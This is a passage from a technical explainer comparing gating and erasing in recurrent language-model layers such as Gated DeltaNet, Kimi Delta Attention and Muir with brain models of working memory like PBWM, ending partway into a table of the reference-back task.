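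Reading a state by its largest numbers may therefore mislead, because they may reflect channels that are nearly always active rather than a particular fact. Very fine differences between the numbers seem to matter little. On Qwen3.5-9B, Haller and colleagues stored three quarters of the heads in each recurrent layer at four bits per number and the rest at eight. The average score on five benchmarks was 83.7, compared with 84.5 at 32 bits. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid model, though, so attention may have made up for some of the lost precision.

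The state after a particular token is also hard to inspect in practice. The equations define a state after every token, but when a model reads a prompt, the software usually processes blocks of 64 to 1,024 tokens and computes the state only at the end of each block. To see the state just before and just after "kitchen", an investigator has to end the block there or run the model more slowly.

### Adding decay to the delta rule

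Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with the decay from Mamba-2:

$$S_t = \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top + \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves the state as it is. Subtracting $\beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ removes a fraction $\beta_t$ of whatever the state returns for the current key, and doesn't affect content stored under keys at right angles to it. The decay $\alpha_t$ then shrinks everything in the state. In the overwriting example, with $\alpha_t = 0.9$ and $\beta_t = 0.5$, half of the old 5 is 2.5, which decays to 2.25. Adding half of the new 2 gives 3.25.

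Each head has only these two gate values per token, so they are easy to plot over a text. A dip in $\alpha_t$ might mark a change of topic, and a high $\beta_t$ might mark a new or updated fact.

Kimi Delta Attention, which the Kimi Team introduced in *Kimi Linear* (2025), gives each key channel its own decay:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,D_t\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

$D_t$ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each row of the state by a separate number between 0 and 1, so one head can keep some content for a long time while the rest fades quickly.

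This also changes the addresses. Suppose a key has two channels, 0.8 and 0.6, and the model stores a 5 under it. The first row of the state then holds 4 and the second holds 3. The original key reads back 5 (0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3), while a different key, with channels 0.8 and −0.6, reads back 1.4. If the second row fades to zero, both keys return 3.2, so the content is weaker and nothing in the state distinguishes the two keys. If the second channel had encoded whose notebook it was, the model might still retrieve that a notebook was in the kitchen but not that it was Maya's.

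### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In both of these rules, $\beta_t$ sets how much old content to remove and also how much new content to add. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses two gates instead:

$$S_t = \big(I - k_t(b_t\odot k_t)^\top\big)\,D_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t\,(w_t\odot v_t)^\top$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The erase gate $b_t$ has one number for each key channel, and the write gate $w_t$ has one for each value channel. If each gate has the same value in every channel and nothing decays, the value read back in the overwriting example is $5(1-b) + 2w$. Setting both gates to 0.5 gives 3.5, as before. The model can now also erase fully and write at half strength, which gives 1. If every entry of both gates equals $\beta_t$, the rule reduces to Kimi Delta Attention.

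Having two gates probably matters less than having a separate setting for each channel. A model with a single $\beta_t$ can write less by producing a smaller value, because the rule does not fix the value's length. But it has no similar way to choose which channels of the key to use when it looks up the content to subtract. The erase gate in Gated DeltaNet-2 makes that choice possible.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and the same state size under each update rule. Gated DeltaNet-2's clearest gain was on a test where the model must retrieve one of several labelled items hidden in a text. With 4,000 tokens of text and no attention layers, it got 37.8% right, compared with 28.0% for Kimi Delta Attention and 27.8% for Gated DeltaNet. But when the hidden item was a long random identifier, also in 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored only 31.8%, while the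 older Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6%. The update rule also made a difference in a much larger hybrid model that could use attention. With 31.6 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet-2 beat Kimi Delta Attention by 1.42 points on average across knowledge, code, maths and common sense.

They then simplified parts of the rule to see which helped. In two versions, they averaged one gate over its channels, leaving a single number for each token. In another, they trained a model that kept both gates but added new content without first subtracting the old. Perplexity, in the first column, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

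| Version | Perplexity on WikiText | Several hidden items, 4,000 tokens (%) | Recall from real documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 37.8 | 29.88 |
| Write gate averaged over channels | 16.12 | 35.2 | 29.51 |
| Erase gate averaged over channels | 16.55 | 30.6 | 28.92 |
| No subtraction of old content | 16.28 | 30.9 | 29.08 |

Averaging the erase gate did more harm than averaging the write gate on all three measures. Surprisingly, it was also slightly worse on these measures than never subtracting old content, though it was better at finding one number among essays (90.6% against 85.4%). Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from the erase gate.

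### Erasing somewhere else

All of these rules can actively erase only along the key they are writing to. Suppose a model has stored "kitchen" under a key for Maya's notebook, and then reads that a colleague has borrowed the notebook. If the model stores this under a key for the colleague, the outdated "kitchen" stays under the notebook's key until it decays or a later write uses that key.

Li and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, add a second address for erasing:

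$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)(I - \gamma_t e_t e_t^\top)\,D_t\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

The erase address $e_t$ has length 1, like the key, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much to erase there. The operations on the old state run from right to left, so the state first decays, then the model erases at $e_t$, and finally it corrects and writes at $k_t$. Erasing last could remove some of what the model had just written. If the state holds 5 under one key and the model writes 2 under a second, orthogonal key, a full-strength erase at the first key leaves 0 there and 2 at the second. Kimi Delta Attention with no decay would leave 5 and 2.

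In hybrid models with 2.5 billion parameters, Erase-then-Delta Attention averaged 28.44 on six benchmarks, compared with 28.14 for Gated DeltaNet-2 and 27.81 for Kimi Delta Attention. In models with 25 billion parameters, it scored 49.38 and Kimi Delta Attention scored 48.31. After further training on longer texts, its lead shrank to 0.14 points (58.45 against 58.31). The benchmarks alone are therefore weak evidence that a separate erase address helps much.

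Li and colleagues also compared how strongly the trained models used the three ways to remove old content: decay, correction at the write key and erasing at the separate address. Averaged over everything, each accounted for about a third. In heads that kept at least 90% of their content from one token to the next, the separate erase accounted for 69.1%, about three times as much as correction at the write key. Decay necessarily has a small share in these heads, because Li and colleagues selected them for low decay. But the selection doesn't explain why the separate erase has a larger share than correction at the write key, which suggests that heads with long memories do use the separate address to remove old content. However, these shares are based on gate settings, so a strong erase at an address where the state holds nothing would count as much as one that removed an important fact.

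A second analysis replaced the learned erase address with other directions and measured how much the erase changed the head's current readout. Erasing at the learned address changed the readout by 6.4% on average, compared with 14.3% for a random direction and 22.3% for the write key. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of controlled cleaning that avoids content in current use. It could also mean that the learned address often points to a part of the state with little in it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what was stored at the address before the erase.

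The erase address and the write key were also nearly unrelated. The average absolute cosine between them, which measures alignment from 0 to 1, was about 0.105, compared with about 0.07 expected for two random directions in 128 dimensions. So the model learned to erase in different places from where it writes, but this doesn't show that those places held stale facts.

Kimi Delta Attention did better than the new rule when Li and colleagues tried to read old values back using their original keys. This makes sense if the new rule removes more old content. Recall of old items is an incomplete test of a memory, because a model that has correctly dropped an outdated location will do badly on it.

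### Freezing the gates

Gangavarapu and colleagues tested how much trained models depend on changing their gates from token to token. In models with 834 million parameters, they replaced one gate in every layer with its average over time, so each channel kept its own typical setting but used it for every token. They did not retrain the models, so the other parts could not adapt.

Fixing the write gate of Gated DeltaNet-2 raised its loss by 0.833 nats, so the probability it gave the correct token fell by more than half on average. Fixing the erase gate raised the loss by only 0.057 nats, equivalent to a fall of about 6% in that probability. In Muir, a related model, the increases were 0.385 nats for the write gate and 0.027 for the erase gate. In both models, fixing the write gate raised the loss about 14.5 times as much as fixing the erase gate.

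With a fixed erase gate, the models still erased. The average strength of erasing in Gated DeltaNet-2 fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67, and the model still erased along the current key, which differs for each token. The test shows that the model hardly needs to adjust the erase gate for each token, not that erasing is unimportant. The loss rose by 0.044 nats when Gangavarapu and colleagues instead turned erasing down to 0.44, and by 0.016 nats when they turned it up to 0.91.

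They explain the difference by how each gate enters the update. For small random changes to the gates, the expected squared change in the state is:

$$\text{write gate: } \lVert v_t\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{erase gate: } \sum_j k_{t,j}^2\,\lVert \hat{S}_{t,j}\rVert^2$$

Here $k_{t,j}$ is entry $j$ of the key, and $\hat{S}_{t,j}$ is row $j$ of the state after decay. The write gate acts on the new value at every token, even if the state is empty. A channel of the erase gate has an effect only if the key uses that channel and the matching row of the state is nonzero. Keys use few channels because the model suppresses negative entries before it scales the key to length 1. In a smaller Gated DeltaNet-2 model, a typical key effectively used 7.4 of its 128 channels.

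Sparse keys explain why most of the erase gate's channels have almost no effect at any given token, but they can't fully explain why the gate has less effect overall. The squared entries of a key always add up to 1, so the formula for the erase gate is a weighted average of how much the rows hold, no matter how few channels the key uses. For the gate to have less effect overall, those rows must also hold less than the incoming value.

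### Why the two results are compatible

Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that the erase gate brought most of the gains, while Gangavarapu and colleagues found that they could fix it at little cost. The results are compatible because the two tests remove different kinds of variation. The first averages a gate over its channels and lets it change over time. The second averages it over time and lets the channels differ. An invented erase gate with two channels shows what this does:

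| Erase gate | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.1 |
| Averaged over channels | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Averaged over time | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

In the original, the first channel always erases much more than the second. Averaging over time preserves this difference, but averaging over channels removes it. If the difference helps the model, only averaging over channels will do much harm.

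Gangavarapu and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. In another test on the same models, they kept the overall strength of erasing at each token but spread it equally across channels. This raised the loss of Gated DeltaNet-2 by 0.084 nats, more than the 0.057 from holding the gate constant over time. In Muir, the increases were 0.049 and 0.027. The erase gate therefore seems to erase some channels more than others in a largely fixed pattern, with smaller adjustments for each token.

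The two papers also measure the gates' importance differently. The ablation in *Gated DeltaNet-2* measures how much each gate gains from having separate channels. A write gate with a single setting per token can still let important tokens in and keep unimportant ones out, which may be its main function. Freezing the gate over time removes that ability. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size and the first paper measured retrieval as well as prediction. A cleaner test would average the write gate over channels in the models that Gangavarapu and colleagues used.

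Tracking the write gate through a text is therefore likely to reveal more about a model than tracking the erase gate. To find out what the model erased, it makes more sense to look at the current key and at what the state returned for that key just before the write.

### Reading selectively instead of erasing

How much a model needs to erase also depends on how it reads. When channels decay at different rates, the rows that decay slowly accumulate content from hundreds or thousands of tokens and grow much larger than the fast ones. In a typical head of the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet-2, a row at the 90th percentile had 14.7 times the energy (sum of squares) of one at the 10th. The large rows dominate what the head reads out. Gangavarapu and colleagues argue that this forces the model to erase heavily when it writes, which destroys old associations it could have used.

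Muir has an extra gate that scales each channel of the query, so a head can reduce the contribution of rows that would obscure the answer. At 1.34 billion parameters, Muir erased with an average strength of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for Gated DeltaNet-2. It also drew on older content. Half of the weight in a typical readout came from the last 79 tokens, compared with the last 49 for Gated DeltaNet-2. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra gate.

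A comparison between two versions of Muir is more informative. One had no readout gate, and the other had a fixed setting for each channel but was otherwise the same. Both trained on only 4,000 tokens at a time, then had to find one number hidden in up to a million tokens of filler. At a million tokens, the version without the gate succeeded 11.9% of the time, and the version with fixed settings succeeded 90.0% of the time.

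The full model, whose readout gate changes with each token, succeeded only 12.5% of the time. To make room for the changing gate, Gangavarapu and colleagues had halved the number of independent patterns available to the write gate, which they blame for the poor result. But the full model did much better than the version with fixed settings at retrieving several things stored at different distances. In texts of 1,000 tokens, it recalled 86.2% of four values stored under one key, compared with 57.4% for the fixed version. In chains of five variables, each defined by the one before, it got 60.0% of the variables and the fixed version got 19.0%. The best setting for reading recent content differs from the best one for old content, so a head's fixed settings have to be a compromise between them.

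## Where brain gates and learned gates match and where they differ

PBWM and a layer such as Gated DeltaNet both must admit new content, store it where later content won't disturb it, keep it, and read it back. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) describes human working memory in similar terms, with an input gate that assigns each stored item to an "address". The table pairs parts of the brain models with parts of a recurrent layer.

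| Brain models | Recurrent layer | What the comparison predicts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go signal | Write gate | The gate is high at tokens the model will need later | A high gate adds almost nothing if the state already returns that value |
| Maintenance in a closed stripe | Decay near 1 | Lasting facts sit in heads or channels with little decay | Nothing restores content that has faded or mixed with other content |
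| Stripe | Key | Facts with the same role share a key, and other facts have very different keys | Keys overlap, so writing one fact can change another |
| Output gating | Query | A fact can sit in the state for a long time without affecting behaviour | The layer reads from its state at every token, whether or not it needs anything |

The Go signal corresponds most closely to Mamba's step size. A shut gate keeps new input out of a stripe and preserves the stripe's content, and a step size near zero has both effects. Gated DeltaNet controls the two separately, with a write gate and a decay. The write gate can be nearly shut while the decay is well below 1, so a token that adds almost nothing can still weaken everything the head has stored. Anyone who looks only at tokens with a high write gate will miss these losses. Gated DeltaNet is closer to PBWM in how it replaces content. Opening a stripe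 replaces what it holds, and a full-strength write under the delta rule replaces what is stored for one key.

Maintenance and decay are a weaker match. A decay of 0.999 per token leaves 37% of the content after 1,000 tokens, and one of 0.9999 leaves 90%. A stripe's content doesn't fade like this, because its neurons keep exciting one another, but it can drift. In *Dopamine modulation in a basal ganglio-cortical network implements saliency-based gating*, Gruber, Dayan and colleagues simulated a ring of 120 prefrontal units that remembers an angle. Random noise made the remembered angle drift over a few seconds, and steady input from a single striatal neuron greatly reduced the drift. A recurrent layer loses content through decay and later writes, and hardly at all through noise, but it has nothing like the striatal input to hold the content in place.

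A stripe exists before it has any content, while a recurrent layer computes a new key at every token. The layer can therefore store a kind of fact that it has no dedicated slot for, but it may also give different keys to two tokens with the same role. If the keys for "Maya's notebook" and "her notebook" are far apart, writing a new location under one leaves the old location under the other. Keys that work like stripes should be much more similar within a role than across roles, which is easy to measure.

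Output gating is the hardest to match. A shut output gate keeps stored content from having any effect, whereas a query weights some content more than the rest and returns nothing only if it is orthogonal to every stored key. Muir's extra gate on the query comes closer because it can turn down whole channels of the state.

### Slots and overlapping storage

If PBWM stores two facts in separate stripes, changing one doesn't affect the other. A recurrent layer stores all its facts in the same numbers, so they interfere unless their keys are at right angles. If keys have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can all be at right angles to one another.

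Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, calculated how much this matters for a simplified additive memory. Each item is a random key with $d$ entries and a label of +1 or −1, and the model has to return the label when it sees the key again. The correct item contributes its label at full strength. Each of the $L$ other items also contributes a little, typically $1/\sqrt{d}$, because random keys are rarely at exact right angles. Without decay, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly:

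$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{d/L}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For keys with 128 entries, the error rate is 16% with 128 other items and 38% with 1,280, and it approaches 50%, the rate for guessing, as the number of items grows. Decay reduces the number of items that interfere, but it removes items by age, including old ones that the model needs.

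People make errors that suggest some overlap too. In a common experiment, they see several coloured items and then report the colour at one location. Sometimes they report a colour from a different location, which psychologists call a swap error. Gong, Belledonne and Yildirim (2026) reproduced this in *A single inference process underlies the behavior and neural circuits* with a model called MemGP, in which all items share a fixed set of points (100 in a typical version). Each item generally depends on several points, which can also contribute to other items. In their simulations, swaps became more common with more items and less common when the items were further apart, as in people. MemGP needs no special rule to produce swaps, because evidence about a colour at one location also affects nearby locations.

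A recurrent layer should make the same kind of error when two facts have similar keys. A model that confuses the locations of two colleagues' notebooks may have stored both, but under keys that are too similar. With separate stripes, errors would not increase gradually with similarity unless the model chose the wrong stripe more often for similar items. Human errors therefore don't clearly favor slots over shared storage.

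Overlap also makes interventions harder to interpret. A researcher can clear one stripe in PBWM and see what the model forgets, but clearing one fact from a recurrent state means removing content along its key, which also changes every fact with a similar key.

### Near-discrete and graded gates

PBWM's gates are either open or shut, and Gruber and colleagues give a possible biological reason for this. In their model, high dopamine makes striatal neurons bistable, so that each one settles into either a quiet or an active state and tends to stay there. When dopamine rose, a stimulus that had briefly activated three neighbouring neurons activated only the middle one, but more strongly. While dopamine remained high, a stimulus that had entered memory earlier in the simulation could no longer get in.

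A graded gate can store a fact little by little. If ten tokens in a row write the same value under the same key with a gate of 0.2, and nothing decays, the memory ends up with 89% of that value. One write with a gate of 0.89 would give the same result. The model may therefore not store a fact at any single token, and a researcher who looks for a peak in the write gate could miss a fact that built up over a paragraph.

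A model could still learn to use its graded gates like switches. The averages in earlier studies don't show whether this happens, because an average erase gate value of 0.7 could mean that the gate is always near 0.7 or that it is fully open 70% of the time. Plotting all the values would distinguish the two cases. If the values cluster near 0 and 1, it makes sense to look for individual openings, as neuroscientists do.

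### Training by reward and by gradient

PBWM trains all its gates with one dopamine signal, whereas backpropagation computes the size and direction of a separate correction for each gate at each token. Developers also train language models with rewards, but still use backpropagation to work out how each gate should change.

Delay weakens both kinds of learning. PBWM handles it with an eligibility trace that is separate from its memory, so a stripe can hold a digit at full strength while the trace fades. In a recurrent layer, the same decay affects both how long the model remembers something and how well it can learn that remembering it was useful. If a write has decayed to 28% of its strength when the model reads it, its effect on the answer and the correction that reaches the write gate both shrink to 28%.

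Tong and colleagues found that this can push a model towards memorising. They use "gating" to mean decay, so "strong gating" means fast forgetting. In their simplified task, each of $P$ items has a usual label that is fixed throughout training, but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are flipped in any given context. A model can do fairly well by learning the usual labels in its weights, but to get every answer right, it has to read the label from the context.

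The model can start to learn both solutions at once. Tong and colleagues calculated how fast retrieval from context grows at the start of training, relative to memorisation:

$$\frac{\text{growth of retrieval}}{\text{growth of memorisation}} = \frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of an item's strength that remains when the question arrives. Suppose there are 100 items, 10% of labels are flipped, and the memory keeps 90% of its content at each step. For an item 10 steps back, retrieval at first grows about eight times as fast as memorisation. For an item 22 steps back, they grow equally fast, and at 40 steps back, memorisation grows almost 40 times as fast as retrieval.

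The model does eventually learn to retrieve, in a time proportional to $1/(\alpha\log(1/\alpha))$ for small $\alpha$. In this example, moving the item from 40 to 80 steps back would make learning take about 34 times as long, and a training run could easily end first. This happened in an experiment where the model had to recall the earliest key-value pairs in the context, with keys and values of eight tokens each. Each token of a value had a 10% chance of being changed, so a model that had memorised the usual values would get a whole value right 43% of the time. Models that began training with strong decay never exceeded 43%, while those that began with weak decay reached perfect accuracy.

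In another experiment, strong decay helped models handle longer contexts. Tong and colleagues trained models to find a logical rule in a list and give its name. The training lists had up to 8 rules, with the relevant one closest to the question, and the test lists had up to 128. Models with strong decay still found the rule in lists much longer than those in training, while models with weak decay got worse, presumably because they kept too many irrelevant rules.

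The results were less pronounced in a realistic setting. Tong and colleagues took Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens, and changed their decay strength before training them to call software tools. Models with weaker decay chose the right tool somewhat more often and called tools that weren't on the list less often. Decay strength made no clear difference to how well the models handled longer lists.

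A model that has memorised an answer can give it without having written anything useful to its state. Tong and colleagues used two checks in the logical rules experiment that help to rule this out. In one, they removed the relevant rule from the context to see if the model could still name it. In the other, they gave the rule a new random name. Models with strong decay kept answering correctly for longer when the rule was removed and did worse when it was renamed. Similar checks should come before any attempt to find a fact in the state.

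### One control circuit and dozens of layers

In PBWM, a single control system, the basal ganglia, sets the gates for every stripe, whereas in a recurrent language model each head in each of dozens of layers sets its own. Nothing in these models compares the gates with one another or ensures that exactly one head stores a given fact. Several heads may store "kitchen", so erasing it from one might not change the answer. A fact may also be split among several heads. A researcher who sees one gate open at "kitchen" has found one write out of hundreds, and needs to test groups of heads to find out whether that write matters.

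Control in the brain may also be less centralised than in PBWM. Liljefors, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct functions for beta and alpha bursts in gating*, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 17 people who saw four coloured bars in a row and had to remember their angles. On half the trials, a cue signalled in advance that the second and third bars were distractors to ignore. Over visual areas at the back of the head, bursts of alpha rhythm (8–12 cycles per second) were more common while people saw a distractor than while they saw a bar to remember. Bursts of the faster beta rhythm peaked there at about the time the distractor disappeared, when it might otherwise have passed into memory. Over frontal and parietal areas, beta bursts were more common just before a bar to remember. Liljefors and colleagues suggest that these frontal and parietal bursts free up space by suppressing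 older content.

If Liljefors and colleagues are right, the brain filters information at several stages, a bit like a network whose successive layers have their own gates. However, they also found signs of alpha and beta activity in the striatum and thalamus, so the basal ganglia may still help coordinate the stages.

### What a gate can see

Whether to store something often depends on what is already in memory. PBWM's gates can take into account what is already stored, whereas the gates in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet depend only on the layer's current input.

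Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, measured what this restriction costs. They compared three versions of a simple recurrent layer. For a single number in the state, and in the notation of the earlier rule $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, the gates are:

$$\text{input: } g_t = \sigma(w x_t + b) \qquad \text{state: } g_t = \sigma(u h_{t-1} + b) \qquad \text{both: } g_t = \sigma(w x_t + u h_{t-1} + b)$$

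The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns $w$, $u$ and $b$. An input gate always has the same setting for a given token, while a state gate's setting can also depend on what came before.

In the induction-head task, one of their tests, a trigger token appears somewhere in a sequence, followed by a target. When the trigger appears again at the end, the model has to produce the target. Any token other than the trigger can be the target, so a token worth storing can't be identified from the token alone.

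Zattra and colleagues proved that a state gate can solve this task with a single number as its memory, for any sequence length and vocabulary size. The numbers below are invented to illustrate their solution. The gate is $\sigma(h_{t-1})$, the trigger has the value 1,000,000, and the other tokens have negative values.

| Token | State before | Gate | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other token, −40 | −10.0 | 0.000045 | −10.0 |
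| Trigger | −10.0 | 0.000045 | 35.3 |
| Target, −30 | 35.3 | almost 1 | −30.0 |
| Other token, −40 | −30.0 | about 10⁻¹³ | −30.0 |
| Trigger | −30.0 | about 10⁻¹³ | −30.0 |

The first trigger pushes the state above zero, which opens the gate for whatever comes next. Storing the target makes the state strongly negative and shuts the gate, so even the second trigger has almost no effect. The state both holds the memory and controls the gate. Training might not find this solution, and ordinary computer arithmetic might not be precise enough for it.

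They also proved that if old content shrinks at every step, no single-number memory with an input gate can solve every version of the task, even with sequences of five tokens and a vocabulary of three. Intuitively, a gate that opens for a target token must open just as far when the same token is a distractor.

They then trained larger layers, with 64 input features and 8 state numbers per feature, on the induction-head task and on a copying task that requires remembering five items scattered among 100 blanks. In the copying task, whether to store a token can be determined from the token itself. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs for the better of two versions of each gate, one with the constant $b$ and one without.

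| Gate depends on | Induction-head task | Copying task |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.5% | 76.5% |
| State only | 83.6% | 27.5% |
| Both | 99.6% | 97.2% |

The recurrent core of Mamba, which also has an input gate, scored 2.0% on the induction-head task and 64.8% on copying. Some of the other low scores reflect trouble with training. The state gate averaged only 32.7% on the induction-head task when it was trained from scratch with the constant $b$, but it reached 99.4% when Zattra and colleagues first trained it without the constant and added it later.

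Mamba language models may still be able to do this, because Zattra and colleagues deliberately tested the recurrent layer in isolation. A full Mamba layer also has a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it. When the target arrives, the gate's input can therefore include the fact that the previous token was the trigger. Zattra and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who show that input-gated models can solve the induction-head task when they have more width and suitable surrounding parts.

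Lower layers can provide context from much further back in the text. Suppose a lower layer has stored that Maya is the main character. When the model reads "kitchen", that layer retrieves this information and adds it to the representation of "kitchen" it passes up. A higher layer's gate reads only its current input, but that input now contains information about Maya, so the gate can open for "kitchen" in a text about Maya's notebook and stay nearly shut for the same word in a recipe. In a hybrid model, a lower attention layer could supply the same information.

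A higher layer's gate can still use only what lower layers pass on, so it can't depend directly on whether its own state already contains the notebook's location. The delta rule partly makes up for this, because the size of the write, unlike the gate, depends on what the state already holds. Information also can't flow from higher layers to lower ones except through the text the model produces. In the nested loops of the brain models, by contrast, a rule in a frontal region can control the gates of regions behind it.

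A gate's value at a token is therefore only part of the explanation. To find out why a gate opened, a researcher could replace a lower layer's state with one from a different text, keep the current token the same, and check whether the gate in the higher layer changes. If it does, the gate depended on context from the lower layer.

### Rival accounts of the brain

So far, PBWM has stood in for the brain. Other accounts of working memory would make different recurrent models the best comparison.

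In the oldest of these rival accounts, described in *On the control of control*, bursts of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex open the gate directly, whereas in PBWM they only train it. *Dopamine and Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* (2019) reviews how dopamine affects prefrontal neurons in primates performing tasks, and concludes that it helps to gate sensory input and maintain what is in memory. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* discusses the possibility that dopamine also closes the gate, with dopamine cells in the midbrain acting directly on the prefrontal cortex to switch it from updating to maintenance.

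Because dopamine spreads widely, this account resembles a recurrent layer in which a single number controls the whole state, such as the decay in Mamba-2. Neither can easily update one item while keeping another, as 1-2-AX requires. Gruber and colleagues add that people have to remember many things that don't trigger a burst of dopamine. Their model combines the two accounts. The striatum selects what enters memory, while dopamine in the cortex makes the stored content harder to disturb.

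*Regulation of working memory switches from striatal dopamine D2-receptor to D1-receptor neurons* reports that activating striatal neurons with D1 receptors, which PBWM identifies with Go cells, made working memory worse, and silencing them made it better. So more Go activity doesn't always improve memory. This may still be compatible with gating, because a gate that opens during a delay would let distractions in.

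Other theories differ on where the brain keeps the content. Mongillo and colleagues proposed in 2008 that working memory relies on short-lived changes in synapses, the connections between neurons, so that neurons need not fire throughout a delay. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation* (2017) points out that prefrontal activity during delays is much more variable than theories of steady firing predict. Neuroscience News' *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses* describes how MIT researchers trained several artificial networks on the same memory task as an animal. All the networks could remember, but only those with temporary synaptic changes produced activity like the animal's.

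How closely this matches linear attention depends on the kind of synaptic change. In the 2008 theory, a neuron's recent activity temporarily strengthens its outgoing connections, whichever neurons they lead to. This can keep "notebook" and "kitchen" in memory, but it can't record a new link between them. The 2017 model instead uses a Hebbian change, which depends on the activity of both neurons. In simplified form:

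$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\,a_i\,b_j$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their activities, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This has the same form as the write $k_t v_t^\top$ in linear attention, with $a$ as the key and $b$ as the value. Mamba-2 is the closest match because it combines such writes with decay, and the changes in connection strength also fade. The 2017 model reproduced human performance in remembering word lists, but this simulation doesn't show that the brain stores the lists this way.

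If memories are stored in synapses, recordings of firing can miss them until something reactivates them. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* describes an extension of the 2008 theory, by Mongillo and Tsodyks, in which cues can bring back these memories. The extension also predicts that disrupting a slower type of synaptic strengthening would damage memory for the order and timing of items but not for the items themselves. Similarly, a recurrent layer may hold a fact in its grid that doesn't appear in the layer's output until a suitable query arrives. A researcher who probes only the output could conclude that the model no longer stores the fact.

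Miller, Lundqvist and others argue that brain rhythms control working memory. In their account, bursts of fast gamma rhythm accompany the firing that carries the content of memory, and beta bursts suppress that firing. Lundqvist, Herman and colleagues (2018), in *Gamma and beta bursts during working memory readout suggest roles*, found that when monkeys were about to need one of two remembered objects, gamma bursts and information about that object increased while beta bursts decreased, which resembles output gating. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* adds that beta bursts predicted the monkeys' errors.

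In *Working memory control dynamics follow principles of spatial computing*, Lundqvist, Brincat and colleagues (2023) suggest that a rhythm shared by millions of neurons could select one item by selecting its place in the brain. If the first object's activity is in one part of the prefrontal cortex and the second object's is in another, the brain can control either by exciting or suppressing its part, whatever the object is. They tested this with recordings from five monkeys across four tasks. As they expected, gamma bursts mainly reflected the order of the objects, while the firing of individual neurons reflected both the order and the objects' identities. In one task, they changed the objects in each of five sessions, and the spatial pattern of gamma activity stayed much the same. This would help explain how an animal can apply a familiar rule to objects it has never seen.

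The write rule closest to this account is Kimi Delta Attention, whose decay scales everything in a row of the state regardless of its content, much as a beta burst would suppress everything in one part of the cortex. The evidence for the account is mainly correlational, so the rhythms could be a by-product of some other control process. The account also needs a mechanism for learning which places to excite and when. If the basal ganglia provide that mechanism, as they could, rhythms would be part of how PBWM's gates work.

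MemGP does without a separate gate altogether. It treats remembering as inference about which colours were at which locations, and uses closely related objectives for storing and maintaining them. While storing, it balances the evidence against its prior expectations. During the delay, it uses its own previous estimates as the evidence, and the pull of the prior makes memories fade. For one piece of evidence and a prior mean of zero, a gradient step on the storage objective has this form:

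$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\phi\,(y - \phi^\top m) - K^{-1}m\right]$$

Here $m$ contains the estimated memory strength at each shared point, $y$ is the strength of the new evidence, and $\phi$ sets how much each point contributes at that location and colour. $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the evidence, and $K$ describes how strongly the prior links the points. The first term in the brackets is the delta rule, with $\phi$ as the key and $y$ as the value. The second term pulls the memory towards the prior, somewhat as decay pulls a recurrent state towards zero. Of the models described here, MemGP is therefore closest to Gated DeltaNet, though it makes many such steps for each display.

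MemGP also keeps track of uncertainty, which Gated DeltaNet does not. When Gong and colleagues cued one of four items during the delay, the average error for that item was 23.4°, compared with 33.4° without a cue. The cued memory still weakened at about the same rate as the others, but its uncertainty fell more. In such a system, a memory's strength would be a poor guide to how accurately the system could recall it.

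The case for MemGP is that a single process reproduces many findings that other theories explain separately, including swap errors and the benefit of cues. The simulations are less informative about how people choose what to remember, because Gong and colleagues used the cue to set the attention weights that do the selecting. In 1-2-AX, no cue marks the symbols worth keeping, and O'Reilly and Frank designed PBWM's gates to learn which ones they are.

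## Tasks that separate opening, updating and closing the gate in people

When someone doing the 1-2-AX task sees an A, they have to recognise it, let it into memory, replace the previous letter and protect the digit, all within about a second. Their next response shows only whether all the steps worked together. In 2016, Rac-Lubashevsky and Kessler introduced the reference-back task to measure the steps separately. In this task, a coloured frame on every trial indicates what to store, so people don't have to work it out themselves.

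### Eight trials of the reference-back task

On each trial, a person sees an X or an O in a red or blue frame and decides whether it matches the letter in the most recent red frame. A letter in a red frame then becomes the new reference, so the person has to store it. A letter in a blue frame is only for comparison.

| Trial | Frame and letter | Correct answer | Gate | Reference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
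| 1 | red X | none needed | open | X |
| 2 | blue O | different | closes | X |
| 3 | blue O | different | stays closed | X |
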